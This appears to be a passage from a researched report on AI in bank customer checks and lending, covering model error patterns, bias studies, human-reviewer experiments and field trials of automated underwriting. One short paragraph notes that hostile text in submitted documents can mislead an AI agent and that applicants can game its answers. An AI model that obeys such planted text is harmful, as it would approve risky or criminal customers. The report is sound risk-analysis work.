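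Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 25% of the time because it always fails on one kind of file, such as companies with owners in two countries. Running it three times would give the same wrong answer each time. But a reviewer who checks a sample can spot the pattern, and the bank can then send every file of that kind to a person and let the AI handle the rest.

The second AI fails at random, so the bank cannot pick out one kind of file to refer to a person. It can instead run the AI three times on each file and refer the file whenever the answers differ. If the errors are independent, the AI gives the correct answer all three times on 42% of files and the same wrong answer all three times on just under 2%. About one automatic decision in 28 is then wrong, down from one in four, but a person has to read the other 56% of files.

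Real systems probably make both consistent and random errors. Dsouza and colleagues repeated their insurance tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The share of tasks a model got right in all four runs was roughly 20% lower than the share it got right in a single run. A model with 90% accuracy in a single run would therefore get about 70% of tasks right in all four. That figure would be 90% if the model failed on the same tasks every time, and 66% if it failed purely at random. On these rough numbers, many of its errors are random.

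People can also exploit an inconsistent AI by applying again. If it wrongly accepts a launderer 25% of the time, a launderer who applies four times has a 68% chance of being accepted at least once. The bank should link repeat applications and keep the first result. It should also store the AI's original answer with the file, because running the AI again may not reproduce the decision the bank has to explain to the applicant.

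### Racial bias in lending decisions

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested language models of the time on real US mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. With the main model tested, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in interest rates.

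Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, so its results are no longer a guide to the size or direction of the bias. Later work also casts doubt on the remedy. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested newer models on job applications and found that instructions against bias worked with simple prompts but failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the employer. With those details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, this time in favour of Black and female candidates.

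The 12% figure comes from hiring, so it does not carry over to loans. But the two studies show that bias can change direction and that a fix that works in a simple test can fail in a realistic one. A lender should therefore run matched pairs of applications through its complete system, and repeat this whenever it changes the model or the prompt. The two insurance tests are no substitute, because the applicants were companies and the tests did not compare outcomes by the owners' race.

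### What the tests leave out

Language models wrote much of the test material, including the difficult sanctions names, the insurance guidebook and the company profiles. Such files tend to be tidier than real ones, which may contain a crooked scan or accounts that don't match the tax return. When professional underwriters reviewed the insurance tasks from Dsouza and colleagues, they accepted only 55% as realistic at first, and 88% after revisions.

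Real customer files contain so few known launderers that an AI is as hard to assess as a human analyst. Suppose a bank tests an AI on 10,000 past customers, three of them known launderers, and the AI flags all three. An AI that catches only 37% of launderers would still flag all three about one time in 20. If the AI also flags a launderer the bank never discovered, the bank will wrongly count that as a false alarm.

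False-alarm figures are also easy to misread because launderers are rare. Nie and colleagues cite a study of transaction monitoring with false positives below 3%, and contrast it with more than 95% for rule-based systems. The first figure may be the share of honest customers who are flagged, and the second the share of alerts that are false. If one customer in 1,000 is a launderer, a system that catches every launderer and flags 3% of honest customers still produces about 97% false alerts.

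Results also go out of date. Most of the due diligence and insurance tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are probably better on average, but not necessarily at every step in every system. In Huyut's test, DeepSeek V4.1 scored lower than the older V4 in two of the five harnesses, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody tried to manipulate the AI in these tests. Real applicants can learn which answers lead to a quick approval, and hostile text in a submitted document can mislead an agent. Someone with a bad reputation can pay for flattering articles that push a damaging one out of the ten search results the news agent reads. An AI may therefore do worse once people know how it works, and the bank will notice only if it keeps checking live cases.

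## Experiments on human reviewers: do they catch the AI's errors?

Sign-off protects customers only if reviewers correct more of the AI's decisions than they make worse. Banks can rarely check this on real files, but researchers usually know the right answers in their experiments. In most of these experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

### Hiring and lending with discriminatory advice

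One of the experiments closest to a bank's situation comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. Each received a loan worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much to pay back. They also added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. The researchers therefore knew how much each applicant had repaid and how well each had done the work.

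They then trained two kinds of AI to predict these results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI's grades, and a third had the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

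Despite the warning, people followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, though they didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following their AI, whether it was fair or discriminatory.

The discriminatory advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

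EU Policy Lab (2024), a unit of the same research centre, reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. Advice that people mostly ignore can still do harm if it is always biased in the same direction. Suppose reviewers would otherwise choose men and women equally often, and the AI prefers the man in every pair. If they follow it 55% of the time, 1,000 choices produce 550 men and 450 women. An auditor who saw the 45% override rate might conclude that oversight was working well.

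The professionals had to choose one applicant from each pair, whereas an analyst reviewing Alder can ask for more documents or refuse. The professionals also had little money at stake. But the researchers told them exactly what was wrong with the AI, which a real reviewer often won't know.

### Better estimates of risk, but no better loan decisions

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 732 people online to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. The loans came from LendingClub, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Each participant judged 40 loans, and most also saw a model's risk score.

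Participants earned points for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Estimating a 20% chance of default for a loan that is repaid earns 0.96, and estimating 50% earns 0.75 whether or not the loan is repaid.

| What participants saw | Average points |
|---|---|
| The loan only | 0.757 |
| The loan and the risk score | 0.802 |
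| The loan first, then the risk score after making an estimate | 0.813 |
| The loan and the risk score, then the outcome of each loan | 0.779 |
| Risk score alone, with no person | 0.823 |

The risk score made participants more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. They couldn't judge their own accuracy or the model's, and in two versions of the experiment the more confident participants did worse.

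These participants were not loan officers, and the task was hard for them. About 26% of the borrowers defaulted, so anyone who knew that and answered 30% every time would have earned 0.806, slightly more than the average participant who saw the risk score. An experienced underwriter would probably know better how often borrowers default.

In a second experiment, Green and Chen had 1,100 people consider government loans for home improvements (*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, 2020). Some estimated the risk of default, and others approved or rejected the loans. Half of each group saw a risk score.

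The score raised the accuracy of people's estimates from 0.75 to 0.83 on the same scale. They had been too pessimistic, and with the score their average estimate fell from 38.5% to 24.3%. This did not lead them to reject fewer loans. The rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%, and the share of decisions that matched the borrower's later behaviour fell from 72.2% to 70.5%.

Green and Chen argue that the score made people more cautious about any given level of risk. Among applicants they thought had a 30% chance of default, participants rejected about 19% when they saw the score and about 9% when they didn't. In the researchers' simulations, the overall rejection rate would have fallen to about 15% if the score had changed only participants' estimates of risk. Participants did not seem to notice that they had become more cautious, and those who had seen the score even expressed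 less support for basing decisions on risk.

A credit officer who sees "4% chance of default" in large type at the top of the screen may give less weight to the kitchens Alder has already sold. She would then be applying a stricter lending policy than the one the bank chose.

The effect may be smaller among professionals. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, finds that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' real bail and sentencing decisions. Studies of loan officers at work are a better guide to how large the effect is in banks.

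### Reviewers help most where they are better than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, much as a reviewer does when signing off.

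The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary, so that different tasks can be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average combines very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

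One of the studies they discuss used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If a bank compared only analysts with and without AI, both tasks would look like successes, because the AI helped people each time. The bank also needs to test the AI alone to detect cases like the hotel reviews, where the person made the result worse than the AI's alone.

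Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The 0.35 figure also comes from only the minority of experiments that tested the AI alone.

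The tasks varied widely, from medicine to writing, so neither average predicts how an analyst would do with Alder's file. The split in the 2024 results is more useful. It suggests that an analyst may well improve on an AI searching the news for Costa, because the AI struggles to tell people with the same name apart. She is less likely to improve on software that compares two company names.

### Errors corrected and errors added in 1,000 files

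Suppose an AI processes 1,000 files and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checks every file and corrects half of the errors, which leaves 10. But she also wrongly reverses 2% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 20 errors. After her review, there are about 30 errors instead of 20.

If the AI gets 49 files right for every one it gets wrong, a reviewer who wrongly reverses 2% of the correct files has to fix 98% of the AI's errors just to remove as many errors as she adds. If she fixes only half of the AI's errors, she has to keep her wrong reversals to about 1% of the correct files.

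The same reviewer can be very useful when the AI is less accurate.

| AI's errors in 1,000 files | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 200 | 100 | 16 | 116 |

The reviewer reduces the total number of errors only when the AI gets more than about 38 files in 1,000 wrong. If a bank upgrades its AI, a sign-off that used to prevent errors may therefore start adding them. The bank can check by having someone independent recheck a sample of the AI decisions she reversed. If fewer than half of her reversals were right, her reviews are adding errors.

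Errors often differ in how much harm they do, which a simple count ignores. Suppose all the AI's errors are false clearances and all the reviewer's errors are honest customers wrongly turned away. She then prevents 10 false clearances but turns away about 20 honest customers. Before counting her time, the review is worthwhile if a false clearance does more than twice as much harm as turning away an honest customer. That is probably true for sanctions alerts. For small loans, the bank would need the fuller calculation of what a referral is worth.

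### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the AI didn't flag it. For example, if the AI raises no alert about Costa, the analyst may never compare his name with the sanctions list. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows the AI despite evidence that it is wrong. If the AI recommends clearing an alert about Costa, the analyst may agree even though his birth date matches the one on the list.

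People who rely on an automated aid can miss many of the problems it fails to flag. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a simulated flight an aid that warned of most problems. Those participants missed about 41% of the problems the aid didn't flag. Participants without the aid missed about 3% of the same problems because they were still watching the instruments.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that London police officers who checked a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct at three times the actual rate. A bank employee does a similar job when comparing Costa's face with his passport photograph after the software has reported a match.

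People do not always defer to the AI, though. Green also describes American judges who often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignored good advice as readily as bad. More generally, people have trouble telling which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they accept bad ones and reject good ones.

Rare errors are especially hard to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to checking luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An analyst who has agreed with the AI 200 times in a row has good reason to expect the next recommendation to be right too. The table above assumes that reviewers catch half of the errors however rare they are, so it somewhat overstates the share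 that the reviewer of the most accurate AI would catch.

Fatigue also makes errors harder to catch. In Norman Mackworth's wartime experiments on radar watching, published in 1948, people began to miss more signals within the first half-hour. Reviewing customer files is more varied than watching a dial, but working through a queue of near-identical sanctions alerts is fairly similar.

Time pressure probably makes analysts more likely to defer to the AI, because agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing requires them to open the documents, find the contrary evidence and write down a reason. An experiment with no queue and no manager may therefore overestimate how carefully people review in practice.

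Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust the AI more, even when it was wrong. In one of them, the explanations had nothing to do with how the model worked. In the 2019 loan experiment, listing the factors behind each risk score did not make people's estimates significantly more accurate.

The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues appear to disagree about whether explanations help. The first found no significant effect, while the second found that people improved more over their own unaided performance when the AI explained itself. Both could be right. If an AI is usually better than the person, anything that persuades her to follow it more often will raise her average performance, even an explanation that makes her less likely to notice its mistakes. A bank has an analyst sign off to catch those mistakes, so a higher average doesn't show that explanations make the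 sign-off more effective.

### Tests of remedies

The 2019 loan experiment tested one remedy. Participants who made their own estimate before seeing the risk score earned 0.813 points, compared with 0.802 for those who saw it straight away. In a parallel test with bail cases, this order also greatly reduced the racial difference in how people used the score. Part of the improvement came from participants learning from the scores on earlier cases and making better first estimates.

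The gain was small, and the score alone still did better. The method also takes a lot of the analyst's time, since they have to work through the file as if there were no AI. A bank could reserve it for the few questions where an independent view matters most, such as whether Costa is the man on the sanctions list. It could also hide the AI's answer in a random tenth of cases to measure how often analysts reach the same answer without seeing it.

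Showing evidence instead of a verdict seems promising when the reviewer can check the evidence quickly. In experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made it much easier to check the AI's answer than to solve the maze. For a sanctions alert, an analyst can quickly compare two birth dates shown side by side. A paragraph on why the AI considers Alder "medium risk" is harder to check, because the analyst would have to redo much of the assessment to verify it.

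Planted test cases address the problem of rare errors. Airport scanners, for example, can add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. In a follow-up published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback. The participants then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again.

A bank could measure how often an analyst catches the AI's errors, which real cases seldom reveal, by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong to her queue and blocking them from taking effect. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 45% and 75%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to spot the fakes.

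People who expect more errors also see errors that aren't there. In the 1,000-file example, suppose test cases led the reviewer to correct 100% of the errors instead of 50%, but also raised her rate of wrong reversals from 2% to 3%. She would correct 10 more errors but introduce 10 new ones, so the total would hardly change.

Adding a second reviewer may not help. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two people monitoring an automated system together were as likely to miss its errors as one person alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the system had failed to flag.

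The second reviewer may be more useful if she checks only the first reviewer's reversals. In the example, the first reviewer reverses about 30 of the AI's decisions, 10 correctly and 20 wrongly. Suppose the second reviewer undoes 16 of the wrong reversals and, by mistake, one of the correct ones. About 15 errors then remain, fewer than the AI's original 20, and she has read 30 files instead of 1,000. These figures are invented, and the result depends on her judging the evidence independently.

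Clearer rules for overrides may also help. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview about a study of loan decisions, reports better performance when lenders structure when and how overrides occur and highlight signs of a mismatch. It advises lenders to track each type of error as well as overall accuracy.

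The interviewed professionals also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well, but in the 2019 loan experiment, people who learned each loan's outcome immediately did worse than those who didn't. Many began to estimate the risk as 0% or 100%, as if the outcome had been certain. An estimate of 10% is not wrong just because that borrower defaults. A bank would do better to show its credit officers results for groups of similar loans.

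### Can a duty of human review make things worse?

Green, who also co-wrote the loan experiments, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some preserve human discretion, and some require the oversight to be "meaningful". He concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these three approaches requires.

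Second, he argues that the rules then legitimise flawed systems. An agency that could not justify using an inaccurate algorithm alone can adopt it by giving an employee the final say. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on that employee, who had little control over the system, rather than on the managers who chose it or the company that sold it.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the score's possible errors and biases, and required a written warning about them. Green objects that judges often use their discretion in harsh or racially biased ways. He argues that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

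He does not want to hand the decisions to machines. He proposes that an agency justify both the algorithm and the human oversight in writing, with evidence that each works, and let the public review and approve the plan before going ahead. A bank has no public vote, but its board or supervisor could ask for the same evidence before accepting human sign-off as a reason to use a weak model.

One reply is that review has purposes besides lowering the error rate. A refused customer may want someone who can explain the decision, listen to an objection and change the result. Green himself notes that automated decisions can deny people the chance to inspect and challenge them, and that some decisions require judgment about an individual's circumstances. If the bank confuses Daniel Costa with a convicted fraudster of the same name, he needs to reach someone with the authority to correct the mistake.

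An appeal can also bring in new facts, which the experiments hardly test. In both the Joint Research Centre's study and the loan experiments, people saw essentially the same information about each applicant as the AI, so they could improve on the AI only by making better use of that information. Costa can send the bank a birth certificate that the AI never had, and an analyst who reads it may easily do better than the AI.

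This reply is a good argument for appeals but a weaker one for routine sign-off. Green points out that a right to human review relies on people who have already been harmed to request it, and many won't know how. A signature also doesn't make anyone accountable if the analyst had 40 seconds and no real power to disagree. A bank can reasonably keep a review for fairness even if the review doesn't reduce errors, but it should not then count the review as a control that catches the AI's mistakes.

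## Field studies of automated and human underwriting

Real lending decisions provide better evidence than most other steps in a customer file because lenders eventually learn which borrowers repaid. In one large trial, car loans made by a machine were more profitable than those made by human underwriters. In another, suppliers who could adjust a model's recommended credit limits had fewer late payments. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the person had information the model lacked.

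### Mortgages in the 1990s

Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from US lenders, introduced an automated underwriting system called Loan Prospector in 1995, shortly before Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. By 2002, about two-thirds of US home mortgages went through one of these two systems or a lender's own, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Manual underwriters had often rejected applicants over a single major problem, whereas a statistical model can weigh a past missed payment against a large deposit.

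In 2002, Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Gail Perry and Peter Zorn compared Freddie Mac's automated system with manual underwriting. Inside Mortgage Finance, a trade publication, reported their conclusion that the system predicted risk better and discriminated less. Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, and the publication thought the study could affect class-action lawsuits against the company, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. The study came out several years before US house prices fell sharply, so it could not show whether people or software would have performed better in those conditions.

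### Car loans assigned at random

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest US car lenders, which acquires its loans through dealerships. In 2013 the lender launched a system that could underwrite a loan with no person involved. It randomly assigned each application to the system or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

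Loans underwritten by people had a profitability of 26.4%. Loans underwritten by the machine were 2.7 percentage points more profitable (a relative gain of 10.2%) and 1.6 points less likely to default (a relative reduction of 6.8%). These default figures imply that more than a fifth of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, so the result may not apply to a lender with safer customers.

The machine also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest. On a loan of $15,000, that is roughly $66 in the first year, so some of the lender's gain came from borrowers paying more. The higher rate may also have sent some borrowers to other lenders. The two groups of completed loans could therefore differ a little, even though the lender assigned the applications at random.

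Part of the human underwriters' poorer performance came from their incentives. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate and win the loan from rival lenders. Human underwriters approved more of these loans than the machine did, and at lower rates. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower, and its profit advantage was about 28%. The lender might have fixed some of this without automation, for example by changing how it rewarded underwriters or removing the sharp limit.

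The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complex loans, people did much worse, while the machine's performance stayed fairly steady. This raises doubts about the common practice of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to people.

In this study, a loan was complex if its outcome was hard to predict from the available data. A human underwriter with the same data has the same difficulty, so a referral helps mainly when the reviewer can get more information. For example, Alder's credit officer can ask to see the signed contracts for next year's kitchens, which may clarify something that is uncertain from the accounts.

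The trial compared people working alone with a machine working alone, so it did not test whether a person improves a machine's recommendation.

### Suppliers who could adjust the model

If Alder's timber supplier delivers in March and lets Alder pay in April, the supplier is also a lender. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that gave this kind of credit to nearly 500,000 customers. The suppliers used a service called Credit2B, whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit.

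On 30 November 2018, the service gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. It told them to use the slider if they had private information about a customer. None of the suppliers knew they were in an experiment.

Suppliers in both groups had already been deviating from the recommended limits, by about half on average, although many employers restricted how far their staff could deviate. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, and no group relied on the machine alone.

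Suppliers who had the slider departed further from the model's figures but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the comparison group's. Most of these defaults were payments up to 30 days late, much milder than a bank borrower's failure to repay.

The improvement came almost entirely from privately held customers with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for publicly traded companies or for private ones that used social media. Costello and her co-authors take this as a sign that models can now use public information that people once had to gather.

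Suppliers' records give some idea of what information they had that the model lacked. One customer had promised, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys", and was grateful to have had 45 days to pay from the start. A credit agency would not have this on file, though a bank might want stronger evidence.

Discretion worsened payment performance among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Orders to the slider group grew 68% more than orders to the comparison group, so the suppliers may have accepted the risk to win business. But the order figures covered each supplier as a whole, so Costello and colleagues could not check whether the extra orders came from the customers who got easier credit. An effect that large within a few months also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

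Two months is too short to show how the riskier credit turned out. Costello also sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the service. Still, the experiment largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes for refused applicants. The slider changed the amount of credit instead of simply granting or refusing it, so suppliers could still see how most of the customers whose credit they had reduced later paid.

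### Loan officers who overrule an AI

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, staff decided every loan until 2020, and an AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions after seeing the AI's recommendation. The economy and the applicants also changed over those years, so comparing the three periods would not show which arrangement is best.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, instead examined when officers increased profit beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned. Officers added more when they used soft information, meaning facts that don't fit easily into a data field, such as a firm's prospects or whether the owner's family would help in a bad year. Their contribution was smaller when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Both findings fit the earlier trials, where the suppliers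 had private knowledge and the car underwriters had a reason to win risky loans.

ASU News reports that in a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, published as *The Power of Disagreement*, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about a discriminatory AI made no difference. A general instruction to be critical may therefore help in some workplaces but not others, so a bank would have to test it on its own staff.

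*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) is more pessimistic about overrides. It cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. It considers a design in which the lender decides cases where the model's confidence is low. If the lender refuses an applicant whom the model alone would have approved, the applicant is worse off, and the risk is greatest when such refusals correlate with race or sex. A lender could also use local knowledge to approve an applicant from a group on which the model has little data, but the paper finds only weak evidence that overrides help such groups in practice.

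A bank can find out which of its overrides are useful by asking officers to record any fact the model didn't have. Suppose officers approve 400 small loans that the model would have declined. For 200 of them, the officer recorded a new fact, such as a large signed order, and 10 of those borrowers default. For the other 200, the officer simply disagreed with the score, and 40 default. The overall default rate is 12.5%, but it is 5% for the first group and 20% for the second, so the bank should keep allowing the first kind of override and restrict the second.

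When a reviewer refuses a loan the model would have approved, there is no repayment record to check the decision against. For small loans, the bank could approve a random tenth of these cases anyway and see how many borrowers repay.

### Racial gaps in pandemic loans

People can also treat applicants unequally when there is no credit risk to judge. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which provided about $800 billion in loans to US small businesses in 2020 and 2021. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government guaranteed each loan in full and fixed the terms. Many lenders received far more applications than they could process, so they had to choose which to handle first.

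The researchers estimated each owner's race mainly from their name and location. In a test sample, 84% of the owners labelled as Black had described themselves as Black.

| Type of lender | Share of its PPP loans that went to Black-owned firms |
|---|---|
| Small banks | 3.3% |
| Medium-sized banks | 4.1% |
| Large banks | 5.3% |
| Four largest banks | 6.2% |
| Credit unions | 9.7% |
| Fintech lenders | 26.5% |

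Larger banks had generally automated more than smaller ones, and fintech lenders had automated the most. But lenders also differ in where they operate and who applies to them. Black-owned firms tended to need smaller loans, which are more profitable for a lender with low processing costs.

Twenty small and medium-sized banks that automated partway through the programme give a fairer comparison. The share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% to 12%. The share also rose at other banks, so Howell and colleagues attribute only about 6 percentage points of the increase to automation. The estimate fell to 4.3 points after they adjusted for loan size, location, industry and other firm characteristics. The banks chose to automate, so this was not a randomised trial, but their lending to Black-owned firms had not been rising relative to other banks' before they automated.

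The researchers also had about 280,000 applications from an online marketplace, which sent each one to a lender almost at random. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get the loan than similar firms with other owners. There was no gap at fintech lenders. Black-owned firms sent to a conventional lender were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up without a PPP loan from any lender.

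The software the 20 banks adopted mainly handled documents, eligibility and fraud checks. Alder's file starts with similar checks, so a bank may be able to reduce bias by automating them while an officer still makes the credit decision. The study also shows why queue order matters. If analysts can choose which referred file to open next, they can disadvantage an applicant without refusing anyone, so it is safer to let the case system set the order.

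*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, finds that applicants' measurable risk explains most of the racial difference in mortgage refusals. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and part of it reflects risk factors that the researchers could not observe directly. Underwriting software that does not use race also approved minority applicants less often. Taking loan officers out of the process would therefore leave much of the gap in mortgage approvals in place. The PPP study could not address this, because its lenders did not have to predict who would repay.

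### When discretion helps

The suppliers could use private information for a few customers and leave the model's figure unchanged for the rest. The car lender's underwriters decided every application they received, even when they had no extra information. A bank that wants the benefits of discretion should probably follow the suppliers and keep the recommendation unless an officer can identify a relevant fact. Where the law requires a person to take part in the decision, that person must still review the file but can apply the same test before departing from the recommendation.

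The suppliers traded with their customers regularly and could notice when orders dwindled, advantages that a bank's credit officer may lack. An officer who first sees Alder's file on the day of the decision has less to add than one who has visited the workshop twice a year. A bank that replaces local officers with a central review team may lose most of the knowledge that made human approval useful, even though a person still signs off.

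Lenders may also have reason to keep underwriters who add little in normal times. Khoei, in *When Models Fail*, notes that car lenders differ widely in how much they automate, despite the evidence that automation performs better. Her study examines how automated underwriting performed during the pandemic, when past data suddenly became a poorer guide to who would repay. An average over many ordinary months, like the one from the car-loan trial, can't show how a model will perform in such a shock. A lender could return some decisions to experienced underwriters when missed first payments rise suddenly.

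These studies cover credit scores, underwriting models and software that processes applications. None tested an AI agent built on a language model that reads a whole loan file and proposes a decision. Such an agent could read the signed orders and letters that now give a loan officer an advantage, so human discretion may become less valuable. It could also accept a forged order that an officer would have checked by phone.

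### Random holdouts in life insurance

Life insurers traditionally ask many applicants for blood and urine samples and sometimes request their doctors' records. In accelerated underwriting, an insurer uses applicants' answers, prescription histories and other data to decide who can skip the medical tests. The insurer can't wait for deaths to show whether it chose well, because a 35-year-old in the wrong price class may live for another 50 years.

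Many insurers therefore use random holdouts, in which they test a random sample of the applicants who qualify to skip the tests. They then compare the price class from full underwriting with the one the accelerated process would have given. If the two differ, the accelerated process has misclassified the applicant.

Suppose 20,000 applicants qualify in a year and the insurer holds out 1,000 of them for full underwriting. Full underwriting puts 850 in the same class and 130 in a more expensive one, and shows that the insurer should have refused the other 20. The misclassification rate is 15%, but the 2% who should have been refused may cost the insurer more than the other 13% combined. If the same share applies to the 19,000 who skipped the tests, about 380 hold policies that the insurer would have refused. Allowing for chance in the sample, the number is probably between 230 and 580.

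Misclassification rates from different insurers are hard to compare without their definitions. From the same data, an insurer that counts everyone placed in the wrong class would report 15%, while one that counts only people it accepted but should have refused would report 2%.

The insurer should choose the holdouts after applicants have answered the health questions. Someone who expects a blood test has more reason to admit to smoking, so earlier notice would make the accelerated process look more accurate than it is. Some applicants will also withdraw when they learn that they need a test. If 60 of the 1,000 do so, and many of them had something to hide, the results from the other 940 will look too good, so the insurer should report the withdrawals separately. After issuing policies, it can also request medical records for a sample of them, though these won't reveal a condition that no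 doctor has found.

This design suits almost any step that a firm delegates to AI, because the firm can check the AI against a slower process it trusts more, without knowing the true outcome. It is also a stronger test than asking a second person to reread the file, since a blood test can reveal something the file did not contain.

A bank could use the same method for tracing owners. For one in 50 companies that the AI classifies as simple, an analyst who has not seen the AI's answer would obtain the shareholder documents and work out the ownership herself before the account opens. If she finds hidden owners in three of 300 such companies, the bank knows that the AI is missing some and can estimate roughly how many. These checks would take up her time and delay the 300 customers.

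A bank can also use holdouts to test its reviewers. If it sends certain small loans to a credit officer even though the law doesn't require it, it can let the model decide a random share of them on its own and compare the results.

### KYC decisions

There seems to be no comparable published field study of KYC decisions. The lending studies could count late payments and defaults, but money launderers are too rare and too seldom identified to count in the same way. A randomised trial comparing an AI with analysts could show which was faster and which refused more people, but not which was better at catching criminals.

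PPP lenders also had to follow customer identification rules, and they faced a lot of fraud. In 2023, John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan reported that signs of false applications, such as unregistered businesses or several businesses at one home address, were concentrated among certain fintech lenders. Howell and her co-authors tested whether differences in fraud explained the racial gaps they had found, and saw no evidence that they did. Automation could therefore have made lending fairer even if some automated lenders let more fraud through.

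Even so, these findings are weak evidence of what automation would do at an ordinary bank. The signs of fraud were not proof, and they varied among fintech lenders. Lenders earned a fee for each loan while the government bore the loss, so they had less reason than usual to check applications carefully, whether they used people or software.

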